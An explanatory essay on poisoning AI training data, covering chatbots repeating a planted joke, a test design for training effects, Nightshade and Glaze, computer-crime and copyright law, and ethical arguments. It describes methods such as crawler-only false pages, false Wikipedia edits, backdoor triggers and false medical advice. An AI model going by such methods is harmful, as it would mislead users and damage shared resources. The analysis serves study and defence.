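In 2026, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes his account that less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were praising his talent, and that Google's Gemini app repeated the claims when he asked about the subject.

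The speed practically rules out training, despite the title of Schneier's post, because developers take months to train and release a model. The joke also filled a data void, because nobody else had written about the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism.

To test whether a planted claim entered a model through training, a researcher would have to turn off live search or use an open model that has none. She would then compare a model whose training data ends before the page with the claim appeared with one whose data ends well after. If only the newer model reproduced the claim, it probably came from training.

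One claim isn't enough, because a model may guess correctly or simply agree with a leading question. A better test would start with, say, 40 invented claims of the same kind. The researcher would publish 20 of them, chosen at random, and keep the other 20 secret. Once a new model came out, she would measure the probability p that it gave to the key words of each claim and calculate:

effect = average of log p for published claims − average of log p for secret claims

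Because the published claims were chosen at random, a clear positive difference would show that the model had learned from the pages. Repeating the measurement on the older model should give a difference near zero. For a commercial chatbot that doesn't provide probabilities, she could count correct answers instead.

Such a test could easily miss a real effect if few of the pages reached the training set. The hot-dog joke is no longer a good candidate either, because news sites have reported on it and a future model may learn both the story and that it was a joke.

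### Has Nightshade or Glaze harmed an image generator?

Zhang and colleagues cite a count of 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, and the combined total for Nightshade and Glaze later reached almost nine million. These figures don't measure how many artists use the programs or how many pictures have been altered, since one person may download several versions and never publish a picture altered with any of them.

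Even wide use might produce little poison for any one concept. If each of the first 250,000 downloads led to ten published pictures, and 0.1% of those showed dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, there would be 2,500 poisoned pictures of dogs on the web. Roughly 12,000 would be needed in a training set of 600 million pictures. The shortfall would be smaller for subjects that illustrators draw much more often than other people photograph them, such as dragons.

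No developer or independent researcher appears to have shown that either program damaged a released base model. Informal evidence on Reddit is mixed. About 64% of discussion threads that mention Nightshade include a claim that it works, and 77% include doubts, so many contain both. In communities that support or debate AI, Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts that reported a tool or code for removing the alterations, or a training test in which the alterations had failed. People who want the programs to fail wrote many of these posts, and a hobbyist's test on a small set of pictures is weak evidence about a large base model.

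### Why the lack of evidence is ambiguous

Developers have little reason to announce that somebody poisoned their model, because doing so would embarrass the company and show attackers what worked. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so an outsider who finds a strange error can't trace it to a page or picture.

The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no model has been poisoned. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of noticing a narrow effect and a 10% chance of publishing what it noticed. The public would hear nothing 98% of the time if the model were poisoned and 100% of the time if it were not. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever both chances are small.

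The lack of reports is stronger evidence against general degradation, because millions of users and many independent testers would notice if a new model were clearly worse than the previous one. New language models and image generators have mostly been better than their predecessors, which is good evidence that poisoning has not done large, broad damage. Poisoning could still have caused a small loss, since a model can improve on its predecessor and be slightly worse than it would have been with clean data. Only the developer could measure that loss, by training a second model without the poisoned data.

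Improvement in models is also weak evidence about whether recent campaigns work. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of Poison Fountain, one user cited the latest models as proof that AI wasn't getting worse, but developers had trained those models before the project became known. Even models released later in the year may have learned from web pages collected before it started. Other users noted that much recent progress comes from later stages of training that don't depend on scraped pages, such as rewarding a model for writing programs that work.

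Better overall performance is almost no evidence against a narrow poisoning effect. A standard test won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger, and it won't reveal a false belief about a small company if no question mentions that company. An attacker who knew the trigger could check whether it worked, but a criminal would have good reason to keep the result secret.

An activist or artist would be more likely to publish a success, but might find it hard to prove. Suppose a studio ran Nightshade on every picture of a character that nobody else draws, and a new image generator then drew the character badly. The poison might have worked, or the developer might have detected and discarded the altered pictures. The studio could tell the difference if requests for the character consistently produced the unrelated subject it had chosen as the target, such as a teapot, because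 a generator trained without pictures of the character would be unlikely to draw teapots instead.

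## Is poisoning one's own published work lawful, and is it justified?

An artist who alters her own pictures before posting them probably breaks no law in the US or the UK, but no court in either country appears to have ruled on the question. The legal risk is higher if she writes false pages for crawlers, and much higher if she posts poisoned material on somebody else's site. Whether poisoning is justified depends partly on the same distinctions, but more on who would be hurt if it worked.

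### The main computer-crime laws

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Two of its offences could apply. The first is obtaining information by accessing a computer without permission, or by going beyond the permission given. The second, which fits poisoning better, is knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and in doing so intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. A victim can also sue, usually after showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

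Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised and intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. Being reckless about whether the act will cause such impairment is also enough, whereas the US offence requires intentional damage. The offender needn't have a particular computer in mind. An act is unauthorised if the person who does it isn't responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is.

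### Altering one's own picture

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues concluded in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that poisoning likely violates the CFAA's ban on damaging transmissions. But the attacker in their analysis is a customer of an AI service who feeds it corrupt input, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. Mignon Zakuga sends nothing to an AI company herself, and her website's server sends her picture to a crawler only when the crawler requests it.

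A prosecutor could call that reply a transmission of information, but would still have to prove that the artist intended to damage a computer and that the damage was unauthorised, even though the developer chose to copy the picture and train on it. An artist who uses Glaze can say that she only wanted to stop people imitating her. An artist who uses Nightshade would find it harder to deny intent, because the program is designed to mislead models, though she might argue that she expected companies to discard the picture.

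It is also unclear when a model counts as damaged. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) discuss an experiment in which poisoned data changed a model's recommended drug doses by 359% for a tenth of patients. They thought this could plausibly violate the CFAA, but were less sure about systems with open-ended purposes. An image generator that sometimes draws a six-legged dog probably falls between these two cases.

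A developer would also have to prove that the damage came from one artist's pictures among hundreds of millions. The law covers attempts too, so the poison's failure wouldn't fully protect her. In a civil case, losses include the cost of assessing and repairing damage. By the earlier estimate, checking a billion pictures might cost about $11,000, which is above the $5,000 threshold. But the company would need to show that this artist made the check necessary.

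UK prosecutors would face a similar difficulty, because an artist has permission to change her own website. They would have to argue that she was acting on the developer's computer and knew she had no consent to do so. If they succeeded, toolmakers could also be at risk of prosecution, since section 3A covers supplying a program in the belief that somebody will probably use it to commit the offence.

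According to Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), Monash University and the Australian Federal Police created one such tool, Silverer, which lets people alter personal pictures so that others can't use them in deepfakes. The police's involvement suggests that they don't consider altering one's own pictures inherently criminal, though it isn't a legal ruling.

Stuff adds that interfering with a model would likely breach an AI company's terms of service. Those terms bind only people who have agreed to them, so they don't bind an artist with no account. Even for customers, breaking the terms alone no longer counts as hacking. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how companies for years used the CFAA to sue people who had permission to use a website but broke its rules. The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading behind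 those cases in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). That decision concerned the offence of exceeding authorised access, so it doesn't settle how the ban on damaging transmissions applies to poison.

An artist's contracts with her own clients may matter more. A publisher that commissions a book cover may own the rights to it and may not want an altered version. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a guide from the UK law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, advises companies that buy AI systems to demand warranties about the integrity of the data. Anyone who sold secretly altered pictures under such a warranty would breach it.

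### Serving false pages to crawlers

A site owner who sends crawlers a false page has a weaker defence than an artist who shows everyone the same altered picture. The page has no human readers, so its only purpose is to waste the crawler's resources or corrupt what it collects. If the text comes from Poison Fountain, whose operators state publicly that they want to damage AI systems, the owner would struggle to deny intending damage.

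Neither law would make an exception for her if she had first told crawlers to stay away, in her site's robots.txt file, and poisoned only those that came anyway. The CFAA exempts law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not someone defending a website. Her warning would still help her, because it shows that she tried to keep the crawler out and that the company received the page only by ignoring the warning.

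She might also argue that a company that requests a page consents to whatever comes back. Cases about email suggest that courts would be sceptical. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that US courts have treated bulk email that overwhelms the receiving system as a damaging transmission. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), an English court held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to a flood of messages sent to disrupt its system. But those messages interfered with working computers, whereas a crawler can store a false page without difficulty. No court appears to have ruled on serving false pages to crawlers. Her hosting company's terms probably also restrict deceptive or harmful content.

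### Planting poison on someone else's site

Breaking into another person's site to change its pages is an ordinary computer crime in both countries, whatever the motive. The law is less simple for sites that let anyone contribute. A false edit to Wikipedia impairs the reliability of data on Wikipedia's own computers, so a UK prosecutor wouldn't need to prove anything about an AI model. Wikipedia invites edits, but its terms of use forbid posting false content with intent to deceive, and a person who knows that can hardly claim consent.

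In the US, the same edit transmits information and damages the integrity of the encyclopedia's data. It is unclear whether that damage is "without authorization" when the site lets anyone edit, and no court appears to have decided this for an edit meant to poison AI. Contract law is more straightforward. The site could sue for breach of its terms, though it would more likely just block the account. The same applies to poisoned comments on blogs and forums.

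Someone who buys a lapsed domain and replaces the pictures that a dataset links to can't claim to be altering her own work. She hasn't broken into anything, but she is exploiting descriptions that other people wrote for other pictures.

### What the EU requires of developers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats data poisoning as a security risk. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, will have to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. An ordinary image generator wouldn't usually count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

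This duty doesn't determine whether a creator is liable for poisoning her work, which depends mostly on national law. In Germany, for example, Schöttner's seminar slides, *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (2026), point to two sections of the criminal code, one on unlawfully altering data and the other on computer sabotage, which can require an intention to harm someone else's interests.

### Is it legal to strip the protection off?

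A developer who runs LightShed or another cleaner removes what the artist added to prevent training. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), by Glaze's developers, argues that glazing a picture likely counts as both an explicit opt-out and a measure to control access. It leaves open whether section 1201 applies to attempts to remove the glaze.

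The statute's wording makes this argument difficult. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) quotes the definition, under which a measure controls access if people normally need to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A streaming service's password meets that definition, but a picture altered by Glaze or Nightshade opens in any browser without such a step. The artist could argue that a model can't access the original picture until someone treats the file to remove the changes, but a court would have to accept that access means something different for a model than for a person.

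The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* distinguishes access controls from copy controls, which let people see a work but try to stop them from copying it. Circumventing a copy control is not itself illegal under section 1201, although the copying that follows may infringe copyright. Lawsuits over scraped YouTube videos depend on the same distinction. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* reports that the companies accused of scraping say YouTube lets anyone watch the videos and restricts only downloads. In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a federal court in California held that measures of that kind are not access controls. On that reading, a perturbation would almost certainly not count as an access control either, because it prevents neither viewing nor copying and only makes the copy less useful for training.

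The EU's 2001 copyright directive defines technological measures more broadly, to include technology designed to restrict uses that the copyright owner has not authorised. An artist might have a better chance under the directive, but she would still have to show that the measure is effective, which is hard when a public program can remove the perturbation. No court appears to have ruled on a perturbation under either law. A developer who detects and discards altered pictures does not circumvent the measure.

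### Self-defence

Artists who poison their pictures mostly see it as protecting their work from people who take it without permission. Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way to protect intellectual property and discourage unauthorised scraping. *Glaze* (2023) argues more modestly that such tools can give artists some protection while slower legal and regulatory efforts take effect. Schöttner quotes a 2023 article by Adomaitis and Oak, who argue that attacks meant to protect privacy are often reactions to earlier misuse.

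An artist can defend using Glaze without settling the dispute over whether unlicensed training wrongs her. Nobody is entitled to receive her pictures in a form that suits a training program. If an imitator ends up with a model that produces the wrong style, only the imitator loses anything.

The argument applies less well to Nightshade, which works by spoiling the model for other customers. A person who asks an image generator for a dog hasn't copied anyone's drawing. Poisoning an art style also affects requests for other artists who work in it. These harms to bystanders are real, but small when the result is a bad picture.

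Poisoning can discourage a company from scraping only if the company knows about it. An artist who wants her pictures left out of training data could say on her portfolio that they are altered. A developer that reads the notice can then exclude them.

### Civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University make a broader case in the Stuff article, which first appeared on The Conversation in April 2026. They compare poisoning to workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls, and to Rosa Parks' refusal to move to the back of a bus. They argue that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if governments allow AI companies to harm people's privacy, copyright, jobs or safety. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal by definition.

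By that definition, an illustrator who breaks no law when she alters her own drawing isn't practising civil disobedience and doesn't need it to justify what she does. The argument matters more for people who do break the law. Rawls required civil disobedience to be public, and expected those who practise it to accept the legal consequences. Parks refused openly and went to jail. Somebody who anonymously feeds false pages to crawlers is closer to the hotel worker with the salt. Other philosophers, including Candice Delmas, defend some covert resistance, but they don't call it civil.

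The article also concedes that because people trust AI systems too much, poisoned models could add to the harms the protesters oppose.

### Sabotage to slow AI down

Poison Fountain's operators would presumably accept some harm to users, since they believe machine intelligence threatens the human species. If they are right about the danger, and poisoning reduces it, the harm from many wrong chatbot answers would be small by comparison.

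Even someone who shares their fear can doubt the second condition, because general degradation is hard to achieve and a less reliable model may not be safer if companies release it anyway. Unlike an artist who would be content to have her pictures left out of the training data, a saboteur succeeds only by making the model worse for the people who use it.

### Who pays for it?

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". Most of the damage may fall on people other than the companies poisoners are targeting. A university group or small company that trains on a free public dataset is easier to poison than a large developer, and has less money for detectors. Researchers with no connection to commercial AI also use archives such as Common Crawl.

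False alt-text and hidden sentences can also mislead blind visitors, even if nobody trains on the page. An artist can avoid this by altering only the pixels and keeping her captions truthful.

The next table applies four tests to typical cases. A refusal signal is any notice asking crawlers or developers not to take the material.

| Act | Who could be harmed | Open or secret? | Did the collector ignore a refusal? | Does the poison stay on the creator's own work? |
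|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Glaze on one's own drawings | Imitators | Open if the artist says so | Often unknown | Yes |
| Running Nightshade on them | Developers, and customers who request the poisoned concept | Open if the artist says so | Often unknown | Yes, but the effects can reach other artists' styles |
| Sending false pages only to crawlers that ignore robots.txt | Developers, their users and others who use the archive | Usually secret | Yes | Yes |
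| Adding falsehoods to Wikipedia | Readers, volunteers, developers and their users | Secret | No | No |
| Posting false medical advice on one's own site | Patients | Secret | Perhaps | Yes |

The first two acts are fairly easy to defend, especially if the artist discloses them. A company that ignores a refusal is more blameworthy, but that doesn't justify harming its customers, so the third case depends on what the false pages contain. Nonsense that a filter will probably discard is much easier to justify than convincing errors about electrical wiring. The Wikipedia edit is hard to defend on any of the four tests, since it damages a shared resource whose volunteers haven't wronged the poisoner.

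Poisoning only one's own work isn't enough to justify it. Schöttner raises the case of people who alter their own medical data to keep it from large technology companies. A patient has a strong claim to control her own scans, but if a hospital trained a diagnostic model on the altered ones, other patients might get the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who relied on the altered scans might misdiagnose her too. Refusing to share the scans would protect her privacy without those risks.

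By the same reasoning, an altered drawing differs from a medical article that deliberately gives the wrong dose of a drug, even if both creators publish only on their own sites and want to mislead AI models. A visitor to the artist's page still sees a dog with a truthful caption. If the poison works, someone who asks a model for a dog gets a cat and can see the mistake. The article can hurt a reader on the day it appears, and a chatbot with live search could soon repeat it. If a model learns the error in training, it could give the wrong dose to a patient who has no way of recognising the mistake. In the experiment with vaccine misinformation, the model's benchmark scores didn't change, so its developer might not notice either. Showing the article only to crawlers would protect the site's readers but not the model's users.

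Both computer-crime laws also treat danger to health as more serious than other damage. Under the US Code, a person who recklessly causes a death through a damaging transmission can face life imprisonment if the rest of the offence is proved. The UK's maximum is also life for an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious illness or injury, even if the act is only an indirect cause.
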